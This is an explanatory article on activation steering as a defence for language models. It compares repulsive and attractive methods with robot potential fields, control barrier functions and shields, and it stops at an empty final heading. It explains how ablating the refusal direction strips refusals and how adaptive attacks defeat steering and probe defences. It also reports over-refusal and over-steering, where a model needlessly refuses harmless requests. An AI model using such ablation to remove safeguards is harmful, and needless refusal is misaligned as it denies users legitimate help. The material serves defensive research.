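# Attraction versus Repulsion as Strategies for Keeping Model Activations in Safe Regions

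## What it means to keep a model's internal state safe

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists in a fixed series of steps, and produces a probability for every possible next piece. The lists it computes along the way are its activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can change the activations during the computation, which changes the text the model writes. Researchers call this steering. It does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

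Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers keep finding prompts that get round the training. Steering the model's activations offers a second defence, and there are two broad strategies for doing it. Repulsion pushes an activation away from a direction or region that researchers have linked to harmful output. Attraction moves an activation back into a set of acceptable states when it has left that set. In the simplest geometry, both strategies move the activation along the same line, so distinguishing them takes some care.

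### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), looks up a starting vector for each one, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Steering research relies on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in.

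Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. The other part, a small network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) writes the update for the token at position i as two additions:

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector equals the embedding plus the sum of every layer's contribution (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

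An activation, or hidden state, usually written h, is the value of this vector at one layer for one token. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes a fairly small model, with 7 billion weights, that has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers per token at each layer. An answer of a hundred tokens therefore involves 2,800 activations, or about ten million numbers. Most steering methods change a small part of these, often at a single layer.

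Editing one layer can be enough because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information in the stream persists until a later layer actively deletes it. But later layers do delete information. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) fed artificial activations into several models and found that the following layers gradually brought them closer to those that ordinary text produces. They describe activation space as a cluster of basins, regions toward which the layers draw nearby states, and steering as moving a state from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, they found one basin for refusing and another for complying. Pushing the activation into the refusal basin at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. If this account is right, later layers may largely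 undo a small push, while a somewhat larger one changes the whole answer.

The model runs once for each token it writes, with its previous output as part of the input. At any given layer, the successive activations trace a path. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) treats this path as the trajectory of a dynamical system, much as an engineer would treat the path of a moving robot. The activation at the latest token holds information about the request and everything written so far. A safety method can therefore check the state at each step and correct it before the next token appears. Each correction also changes the text that all later activations depend on.

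### Why a direction can carry a meaning

For a vector r of length one, the dot product r·h measures how far the activation h extends in the direction r. If this value rises and falls with some trait of the text, a researcher can measure the trait by computing r·h and can try to change the trait by adding a multiple of r to h or subtracting one from it.

The idea that models store traits in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration comes from older word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same vector as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists the traits for which researchers have since reported directions in language models, including sentiment, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. It also describes a case where linear readouts missed information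 the model had because researchers first looked for it under the wrong labels. In a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear readouts could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but could tell "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers two reasons why a network might store features as directions. Much of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying by matrices and adding constants, and these operations can handle directions with little distortion. Models also rescale their activations at regular intervals, which makes a vector's direction a better place to store information than its length. Neither reason implies that models store every feature as a direction. The same paper judges that claim almost certainly false, and the survey gives counterexamples,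 such as models arranging the days of the week in a circle. There is plenty of support for the claim that some features are directions, but Lee and colleagues stress that a result for one trait in one model does not carry over to another trait or another model. Whether "harmful" is a single direction therefore needs to be tested in each model.

Reading traits already works well enough for commercial use. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which computes w·h for a learned vector w, averages the result over the tokens of a prompt, and flags the prompt when the average passes a threshold. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that this adds very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed more elaborate probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and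 Google DeepMind drew on their findings when it put such probes into its Gemini models. A probe only detects, so a developer who wants the model to continue with a safer answer also has to decide where the activation should go.

### Repulsion and attraction in two dimensions

A repulsive method specifies what to move away from, such as a direction to subtract or a cluster of harmful states. Where the activation ends up depends on where it started and how hard it was pushed. An attractive method specifies a safe set, the region of activation space that it treats as acceptable, and moves a state toward that set, stopping once the state is inside. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) bounds the safe set with several flat surfaces, looks for the smallest change that brings a stray activation back within all of them, and leaves activations already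 inside alone. Control barrier functions, which engineers use to limit how fast a robot may approach the edge of its safe region, are also attractive methods.

An imaginary model whose activations have just two numbers makes the difference concrete. Let the first coordinate measure harmfulness and the second everything else, such as the topic. The direction of harm is then r = (1, 0). Let the safe set be all states whose first coordinate is at most 1. A set of this kind, everything on one side of a flat boundary, is a half-space. Here are three ways to edit a state h:

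- Subtract a fixed vector, here 4 units long: h′ = h − 4r.
- Directional ablation, which sets the component along r to zero: h′ = h − (r·h)r.
- Projection onto the half-space, which replaces h by the nearest safe point: h′ = h − max(0, r·h − 1)r.

| Edit | Harmful state (3, 4) | Harmless state (0.5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 4 units | (−1, 4) | (−3.5, 4) |
| Directional ablation | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
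| Half-space projection | (1, 4) | (0.5, 4), no change |

All three edits to the harmful state, (3, 4), leave the second coordinate at 4 and reduce the first, by 4, 3 and 2 units. Projection, the attractive method, moves the state directly away from the unsafe side, exactly as subtraction does, because it moves the state to the nearest safe point. The distance from (3, 4) to a safe point (a, b) is √((3 − a)² + (4 − b)²), and with a no greater than 1 this is smallest at a = 1 and b = 4. The direction of the edit therefore does not distinguish attraction from repulsion, at least when the boundary is flat.

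Unlike subtraction, projection stops at the boundary of the safe region. It leaves the harmless state unchanged, because that state is already safe, and moves the harmful one 2 units to the boundary. Subtraction moves every state by the same amount, so no single strength suits both the harmless state and a more extreme one such as (7, 4). At the strength used here, it carries the harmless state 3.5 units past zero, perhaps into a region the model never reaches on ordinary text, but would move (7, 4) only to (3, 4), which is still unsafe.

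Ablation is hard to classify because it is itself a projection. It moves (3, 4) to (0, 4), the nearest point on the line where the first coordinate is zero (in a real model, a plane with thousands of dimensions). But that plane is defined only by one coordinate being zero, not by which states are acceptable, and ablation sends every input there. A very harmless state at (−2, 4) would also move to (0, 4), which is toward the harmful side. The two states in the table, one harmful and one not, become identical, so later layers can no longer use the difference between them.

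All three edits look better in the toy model than they would in a real one, because the toy model's second coordinate never changes. In a real model, researchers have to estimate r from examples, and the estimate usually overlaps with other things the model needs to represent. Moving the state along the estimated direction disturbs those too, which is a reason to prefer short moves. Projection also leaves the state on the boundary, where a small error in the estimated direction or threshold can put it on the wrong side. Any guarantee covers a region of activation space, not the text the model produces. Tran and colleagues state that their method's guarantees hold only if the learned boundary captures what people mean by safe.

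### Measuring success and side effects

The main measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used test suite, defines it for N prompts x₁, …, x_N that aim at a harmful behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Lower is better for the defender.

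The measured attack success rate depends a good deal on c. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on the same answers. For one set of 520 answers from Llama 3, the HarmBench classifier put the success rate at 1.9%, OpenAI's moderation tool at 7.7%, and a human annotator at 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier missed mostly fake news and fake reviews, while the moderation tool flagged dozens of refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons. The rate also varies with the attacker's budget. A gap of a few points between two defences is therefore meaningful if the same study measured both with the same judge, but means very little if the figures come from different papers.

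It matters even more whether the attack took the defence into account. A fixed attack uses prompts prepared in advance, while an adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model, as a determined attacker would. Stopping every fixed attack is weak evidence of security, because an adaptive attack may still succeed. On Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the method of Tran and colleagues cut the average success rate of nine fixed attacks from 19.5% to zero, but it cut the success rate of an adaptive attack only from 70% to 53% (±23 points over five runs). The defence had also been trained on data from the same nine attack methods, applied to other harmful requests, whereas the adaptive attack appeared only in the final test. Probes have the same problem, as Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

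A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the standard test, *XSTest*, by hand. It has 250 safe questions, in ten categories, that sound dangerous, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The original scoring separates full refusals from partial ones, where a model first declines and then answers anyway. Ordinary chat models already refuse some of the safe questions. The four undefended models that Tran and colleagues tested had over-refusal rates between 20% and 42%, so a defence should be judged by how much it changes the model's original rate.

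The remaining measures test whether the model can still perform ordinary tasks. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from history to law. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems that take several steps of reasoning, so a steering error at any step can make the final answer wrong.

These scores need to be read together because a method can easily improve one by worsening another. Tran and colleagues raised the strength of their own method from 0.001 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Adaptive attack success fell from 57% to 3%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 28% to 77%, MMLU accuracy dropped from 56% to 38%, and GSM8K accuracy, already poor, fell from 13% to 7%. Moving activations so far that the model becomes needlessly unhelpful or less capable is called over-steering, and it happened here even though the method has an explicit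 safe set.

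## Potential fields, barrier functions and shields in robot control

Robot engineers had to choose between repulsion and attraction decades before anyone steered a language model. A robot that moves among obstacles needs a safety rule that is fast enough to run many times a second and still lets the robot do its job. The first popular rule pushed the robot away from obstacles. Later rules define a safe set and change the robot's commands only as much as needed to keep it there.

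### Goals that attract, obstacles that repel

Engineers traditionally left collision avoidance to a high-level planner. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (Khatib, 1986) moved much of it into the fast control loop by treating the robot as a particle in an artificial force field. The goal pulls the robot toward it, nearby obstacles push the robot away, and the robot follows the sum of these forces.

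Each force is the slope of a potential, a kind of imaginary height. Let x be the robot's position and ρ its distance from the safety margin around an obstacle. Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, give the original potentials as

U_att = ½ K_att ‖x − x_goal‖²

U_rep = ½ K_rep (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² if ρ is less than ρ₀, and 0 otherwise.

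The constants K_att and K_rep set the strengths of the attraction and repulsion, and ρ₀ is the distance at which an obstacle starts to repel the robot. The robot moves downhill on the combined potential, with velocity −∇U_att − ∇U_rep. The pull toward the goal is proportional to the distance from it. The push from an obstacle points away from it, has size (K_rep/ρ²)(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀), and grows without limit as ρ approaches zero. A robot that could follow this velocity exactly at every instant would never enter the margin.

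The attractive term in a potential field moves the robot toward its goal. Only the repulsive term provides safety, so a potential field counts as a repulsive safety method. The repulsive term pushes the robot away from an obstacle until the distance between them reaches ρ₀.

The best-known failure of potential fields is the local minimum, a point short of the goal where pull and push cancel and the robot stops. The robot can also oscillate, because the push changes steeply near an obstacle. If the robot reacts a little late, it gets pushed back, approaches again, and repeats the cycle. The push also acts whenever the robot is within distance ρ₀ of the obstacle, even if it is already moving away and there is no danger.

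Singletary and colleagues simulated a robot travelling from (0, 0) to (3, 5) past two obstacles and changed only ρ₀. The robot arrived with ρ₀ at 1, got stuck at 0.5, arrived again at 0.25, and began to oscillate at 0.1. Good and bad settings alternated, which makes tuning awkward. For environments whose layout is known, *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* avoids local minima by building the field from a class of functions that have none.

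### Limiting how fast a robot may approach the edge

A control barrier function is built from the safe set instead of the obstacle. The designer chooses a function b that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside it, so the safe set is every state x with b(x) ≥ 0. For a robot, b might be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. (Control engineers usually call this function h, but here h is an activation, so the safe set is every h with b(h) ≥ 0.) Engineers here call a system safe if this set is forward invariant, meaning that every path that starts in the set stays in it.

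Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Provided the gradient of b does not vanish on the boundary, the set is forward invariant exactly when b is not decreasing at any boundary point. That says nothing about how to behave before reaching the boundary. Some later methods required b never to decrease anywhere, which is safe but far too strict, since a robot ten metres from a wall could not move to nine. The modern condition allows b to decrease, but only at a limited rate:

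db/dt ≥ −α b(x), with α > 0.

The condition lets b fall quickly deep inside the safe set but not at all at the boundary. Integrating the inequality gives b(t) ≥ b(0)e^(−αt), so if b starts positive it stays positive, and the robot remains in the safe set. If noise or a modelling error puts the robot outside, b is negative and the right-hand side becomes positive, so b has to rise, which draws the state back toward the safe set.

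To turn this into a rule for commands, suppose the robot moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f describes what happens without one, and g describes how commands act. By the chain rule,

db/dt = ∇b·f(x) + ∇b·g(x)u.

The function b is a control barrier function if, at every state, some available command satisfies the condition. The condition is linear in u, so the permitted commands at each state form a half-space.

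### The smallest correction

In practice one controller pursues the goal without regard to obstacles and proposes a command u_des. A safety filter then finds the nearest permitted command:

minimise ½‖u − u_des‖² subject to a·u + ∇b·f(x) + αb(x) ≥ 0,

where a = g(x)ᵀ∇b(x) is the direction in which a command raises b fastest. A problem of this type, with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints, is a quadratic program. With a single constraint it can be solved by hand.

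Let Ψ = a·u_des + ∇b·f(x) + αb(x), the amount by which the proposed command satisfies the constraint. If Ψ is zero or more, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise write u = u_des + w, so that the constraint becomes a·w ≥ −Ψ. Any part of w at right angles to a makes the correction longer without helping, so the shortest correction is w = λa for some number λ. It needs to go only as far as the edge of the half-space, so λ‖a‖² = −Ψ, and

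u = u_des + (max(0, −Ψ)/‖a‖²) a.

This is the half-space projection from the two-dimensional toy model, applied to the command instead of the state. λ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, and it measures how strongly the constraint changes the command.

For a robot on a line, x metres from a wall, whose velocity u can be set directly, b = x, f = 0 and a = 1. With α = 1 per second, the constraint is u ≥ −x. If the controller proposes −3 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, then Ψ = −3 + 2 = −1, so the filter adds 1 metre per second and the robot approaches the wall at 2 metres per second. The last column of the table shows the result of adding the repulsive force of a potential field, with K_rep = 1 and ρ₀ = 4, to the same proposals.

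| Distance from wall (m) | Proposed velocity (m/s) | With barrier filter | With repulsive force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | −2.94 |
| 0.5 | −3 | −0.5 | +4 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +8 |

Once the robot is within 3 metres, the filter caps its approach speed at the remaining distance, so the robot slows smoothly and never quite reaches the wall. The repulsive force has almost no effect at 2 metres, but at half a metre it turns an approach into a fast retreat. It also speeds up a robot that was already moving away. Other constants would change these numbers, but the force would still depend only on the robot's position, not its velocity.

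### Potential fields and barriers compared

When Singletary and colleagues repeated their two-obstacle simulation with a barrier, the robot arrived safely and without oscillating at every value of α they tried. They then compared the methods on a quadrotor drone that had to reach a point 5 metres ahead. The five courses were two offset obstacles, one obstacle partly blocking the path, a doorway 1 metre wide, a doorway 0.7 metres wide, and a solid wall. For the potential field, they used a more modern formula and tuned it in simulation until the oscillations disappeared in practical cases. They left the barrier untuned at α = 1.

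With the potential field, the simulated drone oscillated only at the wall and at the narrow doorway, which it could not get through. The real drone oscillated much more and also failed to get through the narrow doorway. The barrier-controlled drone flew through that doorway and stopped in front of the wall without oscillating. Five courses on one aircraft are limited evidence, and one co-author, Aaron Ames, helped develop the modern barrier function. But the tuning effort went into the potential field, which makes the result more convincing.

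The same paper proves that potential fields are, in one sense, a special case of barriers. From any repulsive potential that grows without limit at the obstacle, one can build

b(x) = 1/(1 + U_rep(x)) − δ,

with δ a small positive constant, and this b is a valid barrier function for a robot whose velocity can be set directly. The attractive potential supplies the proposed velocity. The reverse does not hold, since not every barrier comes from a potential. So a designer can turn any such potential field into a barrier filter, but the filter will behave differently from the original field because it intervenes only when the constraint requires it.

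Li and Sun (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Artificial Potential Fields and Safety Filters*, go further and claim that, under a tightened constraint, the filter reproduces the potential field's velocity exactly wherever the constraint is active. This claim appears too strong. Putting their constraint into the formula for the smallest correction gives the potential field's velocity only where the pull and the push are at right angles. In the third row of the table, for example, it gives +7, while the potential field gives +4.

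Barriers do not eliminate local minima either, so they guarantee that a robot stays safe but not that it reaches its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows that the usual quadratic program, which treats safety as a strict constraint and progress toward the goal as one that can be relaxed, can create resting points on the edge of an obstacle. Some of these points are stable, so nearby paths end there. This happened with a single round obstacle and a robot whose velocity could be set directly, even when the robot started far from the obstacle. The paper's remedy is to add another constraint that reshapes the goal function near obstacles.

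### Shields and safety layers

Barrier functions suit commands that vary continuously. Many learning systems instead choose from a list of separate actions, where there may be no meaningful "nearest" safe action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed the shield for these systems in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some trials may be dangerous. A shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe.

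Engineers compute the shield in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows, and find every state from which the system can avoid violations forever. The shield blocks only actions that could lead out of this set.

A hot-water tank shows why a shield must account for the later effects of an action. The tank holds 100 litres, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in any new position for at least three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but if nobody draws water, the tank could overflow before the valve is allowed to close. The shield therefore prevents the valve from being opened when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

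Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, robots in grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The shielded agents broke none of the specified rules and in most cases learned faster, though the shield made no difference to the score in *Seaquest*. A shield can replace an action with the safe action the agent ranks highest or with a fixed safe action. Like other attractive methods, a shield has a safe set, but it does not necessarily make the smallest change.

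*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents a newer rule of this type that allows for uncertainty about the environment. The agent switches to a fallback policy when the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of the fallback's future cost reaches a fixed budget. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a well-calibrated model, every training episode stays within budget with probability at least 1 − δ.

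For continuous actions, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, placed a safety layer after the agent's own network. They had in mind systems such as data-centre cooling, where a temperature must stay below a limit C. A small neural network, trained on logs of random actions, estimates how sensitive the temperature is to each part of the action. If c is the current temperature and v the vector of sensitivities, the predicted next temperature after action u is c + v·u, and the layer returns

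u = u_des − (max(0, c + v·u_des − C)/‖v‖²) v.

This is again projection onto a half-space, with a learned linear model in place of the barrier condition. The formula is exact only if at most one constraint is active at a time. Dalal and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for avoiding obstacles, since one obstacle is usually the closest. When several constraints are active at once, correcting for one may violate another, so the layer would need a full quadratic-program solver.

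They tested the layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship, running each with ten random seeds, and found no violations during training. Training on logs in which each episode repeated one random action gave more accurate predictions than training on logs in which the action changed at every step, but it produced a worse safety layer. This matters for any learned safety model, because prediction error on held-out data was a poor guide to safety, which depended on how broad the exploration in the logs was.

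### Hard constraints, penalties and projection

All these methods address constrained optimisation, which means making an objective as good as possible while keeping some quantity within a limit. A hard constraint excludes every solution beyond the limit, however good it is otherwise, while a penalty allows those solutions but lowers their scores. Projection enforces a hard constraint after a solution has been proposed.

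A penalty can be too weak to enforce a constraint. For the robot 2 metres from the wall, the hard constraint is u ≥ −2. If the designer instead minimises ½(u + 3)² + λ max(0, −2 − u), each unit of excess speed adds a penalty of λ. With λ = 0.5 the minimum is at u = −2.5, which is still too fast. Any λ of at least 1 enforces the constraint here, but at half a metre from the wall λ must be at least 2.5. The smallest sufficient λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the hard-constrained problem, and it changes with the state. A designer could set λ very high everywhere, but large penalties tend to make numerical optimisation harder.

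Dalal and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind before settling on projection. It produced safe actions, but it required a slow, numerically delicate search at every step and a separate weight for each constraint. They also compared their safety layer with the common practice of adding the penalty to the agent's training reward. An agent trained that way has to break the rule many times before it learns not to. They tried six widths for the penalised zone near the walls, and a substantial share of episodes ended in violations with every one. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

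A potential field is also close to a penalty method. It adds a penalty for being near obstacles to a penalty for being far from the goal, and the robot moves down the slope of the total. Unlike a fixed penalty, the obstacle term becomes infinite at the obstacle, but the sum still trades off avoiding obstacles against reaching the goal.

### A barrier in a robot's latent space

In the examples so far, b measures a physical quantity such as distance. Activations have no such obvious measure, so a robot planner that works in a learned space is a closer parallel. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) describes such a planner for a seven-joint robot arm. A neural network compresses the arm's joint angles and hand position into seven numbers, the latent state z. The planner moves z in small steps toward a state whose decoded hand position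 matches the target.

Earlier planners of this type avoided obstacles by using a classifier to estimate the probability of a collision and adding a penalty based on that estimate to the planning objective. Ravula and Ramesh argue that such a classifier guides the planner poorly. Its output passes through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Where the estimated probability of a collision is near zero, the penalty has almost no slope, so the planner gets no early warning. Close to the obstacle, the slope suddenly becomes large and the search stalls. The classifier also scores each state separately and does not limit how much safety can fall in a single step.

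They replaced it with a network B(z) that has no sigmoid at the end. Training pushes B above 1 on safe states and below −1 on collisions, and also teaches it the step-by-step version of the barrier condition,

B(z_next) ≥ (1 − α) B(z).

If a proposed step violates this condition, the planner uses the smallest-correction formula to move the step along the gradient of B. The formula is only approximate here because B is curved. Using the logarithm of a probability or an unbounded score would not by itself enforce the condition, so the correction step matters as much as the new network.

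A trial counted as a success if the hand reached the target and an independent simulator found no collision. With one fixed obstacle, the barrier planner succeeded in 75.6% of 500 trials, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 classifier settings. This comparison does not test the argument about gradients on its own, because the barrier planner also replaces a penalty with a projection and trains on pairs of successive states. Any of these changes could explain part of the 12-point difference.

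The results depended heavily on α. At α = 0, where B may never decrease, the planner corrected 91% of steps and succeeded in only 47% of trials; most failures were failures to reach the target. At α = 1, it reached the target 99% of the time, but only 58% of its plans avoided collisions. Even at the best setting, α = 0.2, 18% of plans hit the obstacle, so the learned barrier was useful but did not guarantee safety.

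In the most general test, where the obstacle could take any position and size, the barrier's success rate fell to 33.0%, compared with 70.5% for the paper's reproduction of the older classifier planner under matching conditions. The paper attributes this to training data from a planner that ignored obstacles, and to the network having too few examples for so many possible obstacles. The corrected planner visited other states, and B was often already negative there. In those states the condition requires very little improvement. With B at −1 and α = 0.05, the next state needs only to reach −0.95. The theory guarantees an eventual return to the safe set, but the robot is in collision at every point on the way back.

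### What the guarantees need

The proof of forward invariance assumes that some available command always satisfies the barrier condition, but this can fail because real motors and brakes have limits. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. A barrier based only on the distance to the car ahead would treat a gap of 10 metres as safe, even if the car ahead was stationary and a crash was already unavoidable. Ames and colleagues account for these limits by choosing an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and letting b(x) be the smallest safety margin that would occur if the manoeuvre began now. The resulting safe set is smaller and, like the shield for the water tank, excludes states that look safe but from which a violation is unavoidable.

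The functions f and g must also describe the real system. Singletary and colleagues designed their barrier for a robot whose velocity changes instantly, then tested it in simulation on a robot that has to accelerate. The simulated robot stayed safe with α at 0.5 and 1 but not at 2. A command that sets acceleration does not directly affect how fast distance changes, so a rigorous filter must also constrain the second derivative of b. Disturbances also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under suitable conditions, a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set, which may extend past the original boundary. Shields depend on their model in the same way, and Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their approach is that it needs one.

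Finally, b itself has to be right. An engineer can write down the distance to a wall, but a learned barrier, like the ones Tran and colleagues use inside language models, may be wrong wherever its training data were thin. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, point out that learned barriers are not valid by construction, and that verifying them is computationally expensive. A barrier in a latent space also has to say something true about the original system. If E is the encoder, F the real system's one-step update and F_z the model of that update in latent space, Lutkus and colleagues require a bound

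‖E(F(x)) − F_z(E(x))‖ ≤ γ

over the whole region of interest. Encoding the real next state must give nearly the same result as predicting it in latent space. Every real state that the encoder places in the latent safe set must also be safe in reality, because a barrier cannot separate a safe state from an unsafe one if both have the same code.

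## Adding or removing a fixed direction

The simplest steering methods edit every activation in the same way, along one direction in activation space chosen in advance. They need only a vector and some example texts to compute it from, not a safe set. Researchers use such vectors to make models refuse more or less often, and to change traits that seem unrelated to safety, such as flattery or output format. Several audits in 2026 found that even these harmless-looking uses can weaken a model's safety training.

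### Estimating the direction

The usual estimate is a difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the activation at a chosen layer and token, averages within each set, and subtracts:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The direction of r shows how the two groups differ on average, and its length ‖r‖ is the distance between the averages. A few examples are enough to estimate r. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used 128 requests of each kind, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used 32.

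Adding r makes a chat model refuse, even though r points toward harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues added it while Gemma 7B was answering a question about the health benefits of yoga, the model produced a refusal saying that yoga could be dangerous. The vector seems to represent the model's classification of a request as harmful, which triggers a refusal. The safe move here is therefore to add r, whereas in the two-dimensional toy model it was to subtract along the first coordinate, which stood for states that lead to harmful output.

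For other traits, researchers often use pairs of nearly identical texts. In Contrastive Activation Addition, a widely used method, the model reads a multiple-choice question followed by either the answer that shows the trait or one that does not. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations at the answer letter. Everything before that letter is the same in both texts, so the topic of the question largely cancels out.

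Each layer and token position gives a different vector. Arditi and colleagues considered only the tokens after the user's request, by which point the model has read all of it. They then used separate validation prompts to find the vector that changed refusal most reliably and other behaviour least. The best layer is usually past the first third of the model. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tried every layer of six models and chose layers between 44% and 75% of the way through.

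### Two ways to use it

Activation addition adds a multiple of the vector, normally at one layer and at every token:

h′ = h + a r

The number a is the strength, and a negative value steers the opposite way. With a = 1, every state moves by the distance between the two averages. Some researchers first rescale r to length one, which makes a the distance itself, so strengths from different papers are not comparable. Strengths also vary widely within a single paper, because models differ in the size of their activations. Joad and colleagues, who rescale, used a strength of 2.5 for Llama-3-8B and 100 for Gemma-2-9B. They chose the smallest strength at which the model refused at least 90% of harmful prompts without refusing too many harmless ones.

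Directional ablation sets the component along r to zero, as in the toy model, so it has no strength setting to choose. Arditi and colleagues applied this edit at every layer and every token because a later layer could otherwise write the component back into the residual stream.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out two weaknesses of ablation. It cannot set how strongly the model shows a trait, and nothing guarantees that the edited state is one the model can make sense of. One partial remedy is to ablate and then add r back, which gives every state the same value along the direction. With r̂ = r/‖r‖, the same direction at length one, the edit is

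h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂ + r

Suppose harmless requests average 2 along r̂ and harmful ones average 6, so ‖r‖ = 4. A disguised harmful request might measure 4.5.

| Request | Before | Add r | Ablate | Ablate, then add r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmless | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Disguised harmful | 4.5 | 8.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Average harmful | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Ablation sets all three to zero, which is past the harmless average, in a region that ordinary text may seldom produce. Adding r back puts them at 4, halfway between the two averages, because ‖r‖ is the distance between them, not the position of either. There is some evidence that this matters in practice. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense, though that model is not a transformer and most transformers tolerate the edit better.

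### Why "toward refusal" is not attraction

Adding a vector that points toward refusal is repulsion by the definition used for the toy model, although it moves the state toward something the developer wants. Activation addition has no set of acceptable states and no point at which it stops. In the table, it moves the average harmful request from 6 to 10, even though the model was already going to refuse that request.

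An attraction-based version of this edit would need a boundary. Suppose the model refuses whenever the state's component along r̂ is at least 4. The edit could then leave those states alone and move all others up to exactly 4. That would prevent overshooting, but it would also make the model refuse every harmless request. The refusal states alone are therefore a poor safe set. The safe set must also include states in which the model answers harmless questions, or the method must steer only on inputs that should be refused.

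Joad and colleagues tested steering without a stopping point. They computed separate vectors for 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, including dangerous requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat it as a person. They applied each vector on 200 prompts, 100 that deserved a refusal and 100 that did not, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. With every vector, refusal rates for both groups rose together toward 100% as the steering strength increased. The choice of vector mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

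Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction largely governs whether a chat model refuses. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) then identified several directions that can control refusal independently. Joad and colleagues also found that their 11 vectors pointed in clearly different directions. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. When they ablated the direction for dangerous requests, the model still refused 30–50% of incomplete, ambiguous or impossible requests. So refusal has several components, but adding any one of the vectors still increases refusal in much the same way.

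### Trait vectors that change attack success

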